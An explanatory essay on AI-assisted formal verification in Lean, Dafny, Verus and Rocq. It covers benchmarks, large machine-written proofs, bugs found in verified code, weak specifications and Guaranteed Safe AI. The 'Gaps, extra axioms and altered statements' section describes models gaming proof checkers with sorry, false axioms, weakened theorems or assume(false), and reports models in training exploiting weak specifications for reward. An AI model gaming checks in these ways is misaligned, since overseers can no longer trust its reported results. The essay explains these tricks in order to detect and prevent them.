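The best-known large proof from before AI is that of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). CompCert, a C compiler, needed eight times as many lines of proof as of code, according to Dafny.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested how often models working alone could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. After a failed attempt, the model received the error messages, and for most tasks it had five attempts. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

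Solvers handle many routine steps in Dafny and Verus, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differed, since about 4,000 of the 6,400 in Lean had no counterpart in the other two languages. These included problems that require several functions to work together. The success rate on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

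Agents soon did much better in Lean as well. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean problems that Bursuc and colleagues had included in their test. The agents completed the whole task, from specification to proved program, for up to 96.2% of the entries with sound premises. The restriction to sound premises matters because 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong.

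Single functions are no longer a difficult test, so researchers have moved on to whole code repositories. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses two repository-level benchmarks alongside CLEVER. Tan's preliminary results on a Lean benchmark taken from a real cryptography library were still weak in May 2026.

People who guided a model closely could already do larger projects. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, the language in which Cetus wrote its exchange. A borrow checker controls how a program shares references to data. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and filled in routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof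 strategies. Extending the argument to function calls took two days.

The longest proofs now need little human help. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days. The mathematics was already known, but a Lean proof must include every step, even those human readers would skip.

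The first attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. An agent can pick an unproved statement from the map and work on it without reading the other proofs. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A large software proof can be divided similarly, because a proof about one function can use the specifications of the functions it calls without rechecking their code.

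### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the same abilities to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

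OSS-Fuzz requires a small test program for each part of a library it examines. The program passes generated data to the library and checks for crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. Each proof had to cover every input that met the stated conditions, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried so far. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports a total of 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library.

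Trying to prove the code correct also revealed bugs that years of testing had missed. In one library, a counter could fall below its minimum during decompression and cause the program to write outside its permitted memory. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed versions.

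The team could work at this scale partly because much the same rule applied everywhere: code should not crash or write outside its memory. Someone can state this rule for an image decoder without knowing what the decoder is for. The proofs do not establish that the decoder produces the right picture.

They also apply only under several assumptions. The code runs on RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops or phones use for their main processor. Each program has a single thread and is statically linked, meaning it contains all the library code it needs. It runs in a mathematical model of Linux and uses a small C library called musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, a different C library.

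A mistake in a library's source code would probably also appear in its RISC-V version, so the proofs are good evidence about the versions people use. They don't guarantee that those versions are correct, because compiling for another processor produces different machine code and the compiler may have bugs. A proof about a single thread also can't rule out errors that occur only when two threads change the same data.

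### Proofs for x86 and ARM

Leip's own project shows why the choice of processor and C library matters. Zellic and the company V12 worked on ordinary x86 programs that use glibc. Before a program's main function begins, glibc on x86 executes roughly ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while musl's has 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

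The team published a proof that covers every run of one such program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Under their theorem, every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. A run may crash before that point, but the theorem still limits what it can do, such as what it can print. The team assumes a particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses memory requests, and no outside interference.

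Google DeepMind has proved more specialised rules about code for ARM processors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of `libsignal`, the software behind the messaging service Signal. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a device's current keys can't read earlier messages. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without help.

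The Signal proofs are especially relevant to rules written after the code, because they concern unmodified code. Chaudhuri and colleagues stated their rules long after programmers had written `libsignal` and proved that the existing machine code obeyed them. The rules still had to be precise. Lean's kernel can check the 6.5 million lines of proof, but somebody has to review the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs depend on.

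### Bugs in a verified compression program

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems looks like this in simplified notation:

```
theorem roundtrip (data) (level) (h : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

For any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing it and then decompressing it returns the original.

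In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

They did find one in Lean's run-time system, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store an array of n bytes, the run-time system reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The system then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. As in the theft from Cetus, a number was too large for the space available. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The blogger reported it to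 Lean's developers, who had a fix pending when the post appeared.

The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads a ZIP file's header. The header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents that built lean-zip had not proved anything about the parser.

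Both attacks relied on the same unchecked size field in the header. If the parser's specification had required the stated size to fit within the file, proving that the parser met it would have prevented both attacks on lean-zip. The bug in the run-time system would still have affected other Lean programs.

The proofs aren't the only reason the rest of the code has a clean record. Lean manages memory automatically and checks array bounds, and even the parser, which had no theorems, caused no memory errors of its own. A 2011 study of CompCert, which kirancodes also mentions, offers a better comparison. Testing found bugs in the compiler's unverified parts but none in its verified optimisation passes.

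### When the proof is about a copy of the program

Lean-zip is written in Lean, so its theorems are about the program that people compile and run. Many projects instead translate existing code into a proof language and prove theorems about the translation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 model a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs in the real code. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show the toolkit is correct, because the proofs cover only the Lean model.

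FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its research partners, has the same gap. It produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that the system's paper, Lean description and running code agree. FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean, which the team has proved sound, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The evidence for the fast verifier's correctness is that it agreed with the slow one on every test.

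The shop's refund monitor is written in Python. An agent could translate it into Lean and prove that it never calls `pay` when the log already contains three refunds for that customer in that month. The shop would still depend on the translation, the lock and the database that stores the log. The proof also wouldn't cover a refund that someone makes by hand on the payment company's website.

### Gaps, extra axioms and altered statements

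A model that can't find a proof may look for another way to make the checker accept its work. Here is the earlier specification of `approve` as a theorem in Lean:

```
theorem within_budget (claims : List Int) (budget : Int)
    (h : 0 ≤ budget) : approve claims budget ≤ budget := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` stands for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning so that people can work on a large project in any order. Other theorems can then use `within_budget` as if someone had proved it.

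The model could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```
axiom obvious : ∀ claims budget, approve claims budget ≤ budget
```

This axiom is false. If the list is empty and the budget is −1, the function returns 0, which exceeds the budget. Anyone who accepts the axiom can therefore prove a contradiction, and from it any other statement.

Lean's command `#print axioms within_budget` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms. A gap appears in the list as `sorryAx`, and the invented axiom appears under its own name.

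The command doesn't help if the model changes the theorem. For example, the model could replace the condition `0 ≤ budget` with `budget < budget`. No number is less than itself, so the theorem would not apply to any case and would be easy to prove without extra axioms. The model could also leave the theorem alone and redefine `approve` to always return 0.

To prevent this, the harness has to stop the model from changing the statement and the definitions it depends on. Bursuc and colleagues gave models a fixed file with marked gaps and inserted only the text written for those gaps. They also searched that text for known tricks, including some they had discovered when models cheated in their experiments. In Verus, for example, `assume(false)` makes the checker assume something impossible, after which it accepts anything. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a comparator program, which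 confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library, and rechecked all 29,511 theorems on which the result depends.

Even without cheating, the statement proved may not be the one the author meant. Lean's elaborator translates what people write into the simpler language that the kernel checks. The Ethereum Foundation notes that a bug in the elaborator can't make the kernel accept a falsehood, but could lead it to check a valid proof of the wrong statement.

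Even without tampering with anything, a model can satisfy a weak specification and fail to do the intended job. Tan trained models on Dafny problems and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted their programs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but the models had learned to exploit badly written specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable problems and changed the training method, the share of programs that passed rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%. The shop's specification is also weak, because a function that rejects every claim satisfies `paid <= budget`.

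### The Lean flaw of September 2026

Lean can evaluate an expression by following the logical definitions step by step, or by compiling the expression and running it, which is much faster. When a proof uses the command `native_decide`, Lean compiles and runs the expression and accepts the result as a fact.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function whose logical definition and compiled code gave different answers. The security company found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The function extracts part of a string. If a program asked for one byte at a very distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. A proof could use the definition to show that the result was empty and the compiled code to show that it wasn't. Trail of Bits used this contradiction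 to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The fault was in the compiled code for strings, and the kernel worked correctly. `native_decide` adds an axiom for each result, and the kernel accepts axioms without checking them. `#print axioms` listed this axiom, so anyone who ran the command could see that the proof depended on the compiler. Anthropic's long proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it was not affected.

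Lean's developers made two fixes. The first, merged about three hours after the report, corrected the function's unsafe use of memory. The second, five days after the report, made the compiled code agree with the logical definition. Stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the flaw, and the first patched version is a test release of 4.34.0.

The kernel can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. `#print axioms` does not protect against kernel errors. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people use these versions to check each other's results, since two independent versions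 are unlikely to have the same bug. A team that accepts proofs from an agent could run two kernels with little extra effort.

### Rules that nobody stated

A generic rule such as "never crash" doesn't cover logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule specific to its purpose. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs in a database program and three compression and image libraries. When the model tried to prove the code correct informally, without a proof checker, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers told it which rule to check and eight if it had to work out the rule from the code. With ordinary code review, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without it.

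The function `approve` has a bug of this kind. Suppose the budget is £10 and the first claim is −£100, perhaps because someone entered a correction as a claim. The function accepts it and raises the amount left to £110, so it can then approve a claim for £110. It returns a total of £10, which the proved postcondition allows, even though one customer receives eleven times the budget. A precondition that every claim must be at least zero would have excluded this case, but the proof succeeded without it.

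## Where does the specification come from when nobody has written one?

The condition missing from `approve` is easy to overlook because everything the specification does state is true. Tests can have the same weakness. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, illustrate their method with a test for a sorting function. In simplified notation:

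```
for every list of whole numbers:
    result = my_sort(list)
    no item in result is larger than the next one
```

A function that always returns an empty list passes this test, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. The missing condition is that the result contains the same items as the original list, each the same number of times. This gap is easy to fill because sorting has a textbook definition. The shop's rules have none, and neither do the rules of most software.

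### Specifications that are too weak or too strict

A specification is too weak if it accepts a wrong result and too strict if it rejects a right one, and it can be both at once. Suppose someone changes the sorting test to require each item to be smaller than the next. Given the input [2, 1, 1], the test still accepts an empty list, which is wrong, and now rejects the correct result, [1, 1, 2], because the two 1s are equal.

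Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a way to measure both errors before anyone has written a program. It starts with tests, each of which pairs an input with its right output. A specification that rejects any of these outputs is too strict. To measure weakness, a tool alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. Here are three specifications applied to possible results for [2, 1, 1]:

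| Result | Correct? | In order | Strictly increasing | In order, with the same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 2] | Yes | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| [] | No | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [1, 2] | No | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2, 1, 1] | No | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The first two specifications detect only one of the three wrong results. If the tool had tried only [2, 1, 1], those two specifications would have looked as good as the third one, so the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI models make. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strict and "complete" if it isn't too weak. "Sound" has a different meaning when applied to checkers.

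Developers can also test a specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes. The specification proposed in the previous section was that the shop's refund monitor never calls `pay` when the log already contains three refunds for that customer in that month. If a developer deletes the line that adds refunds to the log, the log stays empty and the monitor pays every refund, but it still meets this specification. The specification must therefore also require every payment to have its own log entry. Requiring every entry to have a payment would be too strict, because a crash can leave an entry without one.

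Experts miss such gaps too. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". It required every item in the result to be in both lists and no item to appear twice, so an empty result always satisfied it. Automated tests with altered outputs exposed the gap, and the repaired version requires the result to contain every item that is in both lists and no others. According to Lahiri, the same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

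Benchmarks can have this problem too, as with the faulty reference specifications in CLEVER. A benchmark that compares a model's work with a faulty reference can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones.

Tests of AI agents that repair security bugs often rely on a weak specification, which is that the program no longer crashes on the input that revealed the bug. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes an experiment at Northwestern University with 112 real bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for their own fixes only about 61% of the time. One patch for a bug in PHP raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

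### Translating a rule from ordinary language

The manager's limit of three refunds a month is ambiguous, because "a month" could mean a calendar month or any 30 days in a row. The shop's monitor counts calendar months, so a customer can get three refunds on 31 January and three more on 1 February. In a similar example from Lahiri, "remove duplicates" could turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], depending on whether one copy of the 2 should stay. A model that translates such a request has to choose one meaning, and it may not mention the choice.

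Models can still write useful specifications from descriptions. In one experiment that Lahiri cites, model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, trained models to write specifications in Lean. Training requires a cheap way to grade thousands of attempts, and the obvious way is to try each specification on examples with known answers. But a condition in Lean may refer to infinitely many numbers, so that even one example needs a proof. The team's solution is to write each postcondition twice. For the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the pair could look like this:

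```
declarative:  result divides a and b,
              and no larger number divides both
executable:   result divides a and b,
              and no number from result + 1 to min(a, b)
              divides both
```

The declarative version is closer to what a person means. Lean can run the executable version on an example because there are only finitely many numbers to try. A theorem states that the two versions agree on every valid input, so testing the executable version also tests the declarative one.

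The team started with 3,109 programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. For each, it fixed a set of right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs before any model wrote a specification. AI judges also checked whether the specification captured the puzzle's description. The system produced accepted files for 3,037 puzzles, but only 34.8% of the puzzles passed every stage on the first attempt.

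Some of the accepted files were still wrong. Attempts to prove the equivalence theorems exposed errors in 31 of the 3,037. One of the researchers reviewed 300 files by hand and found errors in 21, and proving the solutions correct exposed one more. In nine of the 300, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the puzzle, so the theorem that they agree was true and proving it could not reveal the error.

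After training, the team's larger model wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt for 65.7% of the 300 reviewed puzzles. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general-purpose models in the comparison, did so for 57.7%. These scores depend on the tests and the AI judges, so two of the researchers checked 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and confirmed 90. All the errors they found concerned which inputs count as valid. The specification of `approve` had the same kind of error, since it allowed negative claims.

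Giving the model examples can help a great deal. On Verina, a separate benchmark of 189 problems, adding test cases to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt score from 42.1% to 85.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 77.8% to 86.2%. Examples can settle questions that a description leaves open, though some of the gain may come from showing the model what format to use.

A LeetCode puzzle is much easier to specify than the shop's rules because it describes a self-contained function, states the limits on its inputs and has a known solution. Lahiri points out that real software has side effects and data that changes over time, and that researchers have hardly tested translation on such programs.

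Written standards are a better starting point than a manager's sentence. 3DGen, another system Lahiri describes, uses several AI agents to turn the documents that define internet protocols into specifications in a small language for data formats. A verified tool then generates the C or Rust code that reads the data, and 3DGen has handled 20 standard formats this way. Since the code follows from the specification, a reviewer can concentrate on whether the specification matches the standard.

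### When one model writes both the specification and the code

A model that writes both a program and its specification can make them agree by weakening the specification. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues' system generates the parts in a fixed order and locks each part after it passes its tests. When the program fails, the model can repair only the faulty block, not the specification.

One of the AI judges also rejects specifications that merely restate the algorithm, since they would repeat any mistake in it.

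Models can also exploit the tests. During training, Wang and colleagues gave no reward for programs that contained the answers to the given test cases. They also ignored any test that didn't call the model's own code, since such a test could pass no matter what code the model wrote.

### Inferring rules from existing code

If a program already exists, a tool can try to infer its rules from its behavior. Daikon runs a program, records the values of its variables and proposes conditions that were true in every recorded run. If a bug occurs in those runs, the proposed conditions may describe the buggy behavior.

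The agent built by Maaz and colleagues looks beyond a function's behaviour to its name, comments and documentation, and to how other code calls it. It then proposes a rule and writes a test that checks the rule on many generated inputs. If the test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the rule is wrong. If the test passes, the agent checks whether the test was meaningful. In one run, it found that it had wrapped a test in code that caught every error, so the test could never fail. Without the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

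A rule that comes from outside the code is less likely to repeat the code's mistakes. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. Claude tested the function using a fact from statistics, that this distribution contains only positive numbers, and got some negative results. In another library, a function was supposed to divide a dictionary into pieces but kept returning the first piece. Claude caught this with the general rule that the pieces should add up to the original.

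Outside knowledge can also mislead the agent. It reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter gave a day other than Sunday in some years. This happened only with the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that the function worked as intended because the calendar systems differ. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which rule is right.

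Using Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the agent wrote 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. The team reviewed 50 and found that 56% described real bugs. When the model scored all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

Code-Augur, described in Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, writes inferred rules into a program's source code as permanent assertions, for example that two records have the same number of channels. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that break the assertions and is rewarded for inputs that come closer to breaking them. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI agents.

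A failed assertion shows that the program and the rule disagree, but somebody still has to work out which is wrong. Fuzzing also can't expose a mistaken rule that the program follows consistently. Suppose the manager wanted to allow at most three refunds in any 30 days, but the shop's monitor counts them by calendar month. An agent that reads the monitor will infer the calendar-month limit, and no input will break that rule because the monitor enforces it.

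### A test with 21 known bugs

In the bug-finding test from the previous section, Claude Mythos 5 did much better when given the rule to check. The full report, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), compares four methods on bugs that people had already found and fixed. According to Help Net Security, nine of the 21 bugs came from the database program SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli.

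Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before the fix. In one set of trials it also received the rule that the bug broke, and in the other it had to work out the rule itself. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. Each method had three runs per bug, and a bug counted as found if any input in any run gave different results in the old and fixed versions.

| Method | Found with the rule | Found without the rule |
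|---|---|---|
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 1 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 | 0 |

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs and uses a solver to find input values that lead to a particular outcome. The model found its 13 bugs there by reading the code.

Stating a rule narrows an open-ended search to a search for an input that breaks the rule. This helped informal proofs most, probably because a proof needs a statement to prove. Without the rule, the model first had to choose a statement, and if it chose the wrong one, a correct proof wouldn't reveal the bug. A code reviewer can notice something odd without choosing a rule first, which may be why review did better in the trials without a stated rule.

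Proofs can also find bugs that review misses when the rule is a general one. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a project to verify the C++ code of the Monad blockchain. A proof about the storage code exposed undefined behaviour (an operation for which C++ guarantees no particular result). Ordinary review by Claude had missed the bug.

The experiment with 21 bugs doesn't show that a team would get the same benefit from writing down its rules in advance. The researchers knew each bug, so they could supply exactly the rule it broke. SQLite's developers would have to choose among a huge number of possible rules and might never think of the right one. A single rule also suggests which part of the program to examine, and may bias the model toward reporting a violation. If the model had to check a thousand rules that the program rarely broke, it would have far more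 work and more chances to raise false alarms. The experiment compared giving the model the exact rule with giving it no rule, and a list written in advance would probably produce results somewhere between the two.

The grading also depended on hindsight, because the researchers used the fixed version of each program to identify wrong results. New code has no fixed version, so a person has to decide whether a surprising result breaks a rule.

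Newer models can work out more of the rules themselves. When they reviewed the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised and ten of the other 12, so it can find bugs that it doesn't remember.

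The scores also leave out 316 other bugs that, according to Help Net Security, the runs found in the same old versions. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them.

A separate search for new bugs used informal proofs to find several dozen faults in the Rust compiler's type safety and more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether programs can safely run inside the operating system. One of the Rust faults lets a program written entirely in safe Rust access memory it has already released. An interface that depends on Rust's types also depends on the compiler checking those types correctly.

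In all these cases, the model could get the rule from the code or from public knowledge. PNG images follow a published standard, and Rust's designers have said for years that safe code can't use freed memory. But nothing in `refund` or any public document indicates that the shop's manager wants to allow three refunds a month and not four, so even a better model would have to ask.

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports a less formal test with a similar pattern. Five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in production, then reviewed their own work. They caught the serious failures 13% of the time in ordinary review and 100% of the time when the tester asked the right question. One program retried failed requests after a fixed series of waits. The models approved it. When the tester asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used it at once, they answered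 that the clients would all retry together and overload the server. The question contained most of the missing rule, and the tester could ask it only because the problem was already familiar.

### How people confirm a specification they did not write

According to Lahiri, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, because no one else knows what the user intended. Most users can't judge a formula in Lean, but they can usually judge an example.

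TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several candidate programs from the same request. It then looks for inputs for which the programs give different outputs and asks the user about them. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has decided that each shared element should appear only once, and TiCoder discards the programs that return duplicates. The user can also answer that the result is undefined.

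In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. For larger pieces of code, generating enough different candidates takes a lot of compute.

The shop's manager could confirm the refund limit in this way. Suppose a model writes one monitor that counts refunds by calendar month and another that counts them over any 30 days. A search for customers whom they treat differently could produce these two cases:

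| Refunds so far | New claim | Calendar month | Any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 18 and 31 January | 1 February | Pay | Refuse |
| 1, 2 and 3 January | 31 January | Refuse | Pay |

The manager can decide both cases without reading any code, and the developer can keep the answers as tests.

If all the candidates make the same wrong assumption, comparing them won't reveal it. For example, if every version of `approve` accepts negative claims, nobody will ask the manager about a claim of −£100. The developer can reduce this risk by also asking about extreme cases on which the candidates agree, such as negative, empty or repeated claims.

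Some specifications take an expert time to read. Before reporting bugs to maintainers, Maaz and colleagues sent the most important candidates to three expert reviewers, who spent an average of one hour on each. The team discarded a report if any reviewer was unsure about it. Broader conditions can reduce the reading. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen condition on a whole module can replace hundreds of conditions on its separate functions. For the refund monitor, a useful condition of this kind is that every payment has its own log entry.

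A confirmed specification also has to change when the rule does. If the manager later raises the limit to five refunds, a saved test that checks that the fourth is refused will fail even though the new monitor is correct. An agent told to make all the tests pass might then restore the old limit, so the developer has to ask the manager which earlier answers still apply.

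## Which safety rules can be written down before deployment?

The shop's refund limit concerns events that the shop's software records, but whether a robot will injure someone or a new drug will harm a patient depends on the world outside the computer. Proving anything about such harm requires a mathematical description of that world as well as a rule, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a good enough description.

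### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees, which need three components. A world model predicts the possible effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

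Suppose a warehouse robot's arm must never touch a person while it is moving. The world model assumes that people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, that the sensors detect everyone, and that the arm can stop within half a second, travelling at most 0.3 metres while braking. A person can come 1 metre closer in that time, so the gap can shrink by at most 1.3 metres. The verifier can therefore prove that the arm meets the specification if it starts braking whenever anyone is within 1.4 metres.

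This model allows every path within the speed limit, so it doesn't predict where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, since a model that predicted people accurately would be a general AI. But the proof doesn't cover anyone who exceeds the limit, such as a person running at 3 metres per second.

The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider only the top three levels strong. Ordinary testing ranks much lower because testers can miss a failure and conditions change. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, then do worse once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively.

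### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

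The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order, which could produce a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements of it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

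*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann also suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone. This check requires a model of a tiny patch of the cell's surface instead of a whole body.

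Like a cautious type checker, this test would raise false alarms, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the wider screening system based on it is too hard to build with current technology. The test also wouldn't cover the use of a gene-editing tool to insert harmful DNA into a cell, another danger Dickson mentions.

Part of the disagreement is about which rule to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. If people list the forbidden sequences, the machine can check each order against the list without simulating what the sequence would do in the human body. But the list won't include dangerous viruses that nobody has discovered yet.

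### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and propose including this possibility in the guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Estimating ε is also difficult when nobody knows what the model has left out.

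Shorter plans are easier to verify. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced AI controls a machine, with a simple, cautious controller as backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the next step or two. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree. This works for a robot arm, which can usually stop safely, but not for an agent that has just sent a confidential email, because it has no safe state to return to.

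Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need a good understanding of the world to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably. Even if they are right, people may not be able to check such a model, and the guarantee depends on their being able to trust it. Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

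Ammann limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuitable for chatbots. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked what share of economically valuable work those areas would cover, and how anyone could set reliable bounds on human psychology. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage, but does not estimate the share.

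### What ARIA's programme has done

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which ends in late 2027. David Dalrymple, its first director, planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency cancelled this plan because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

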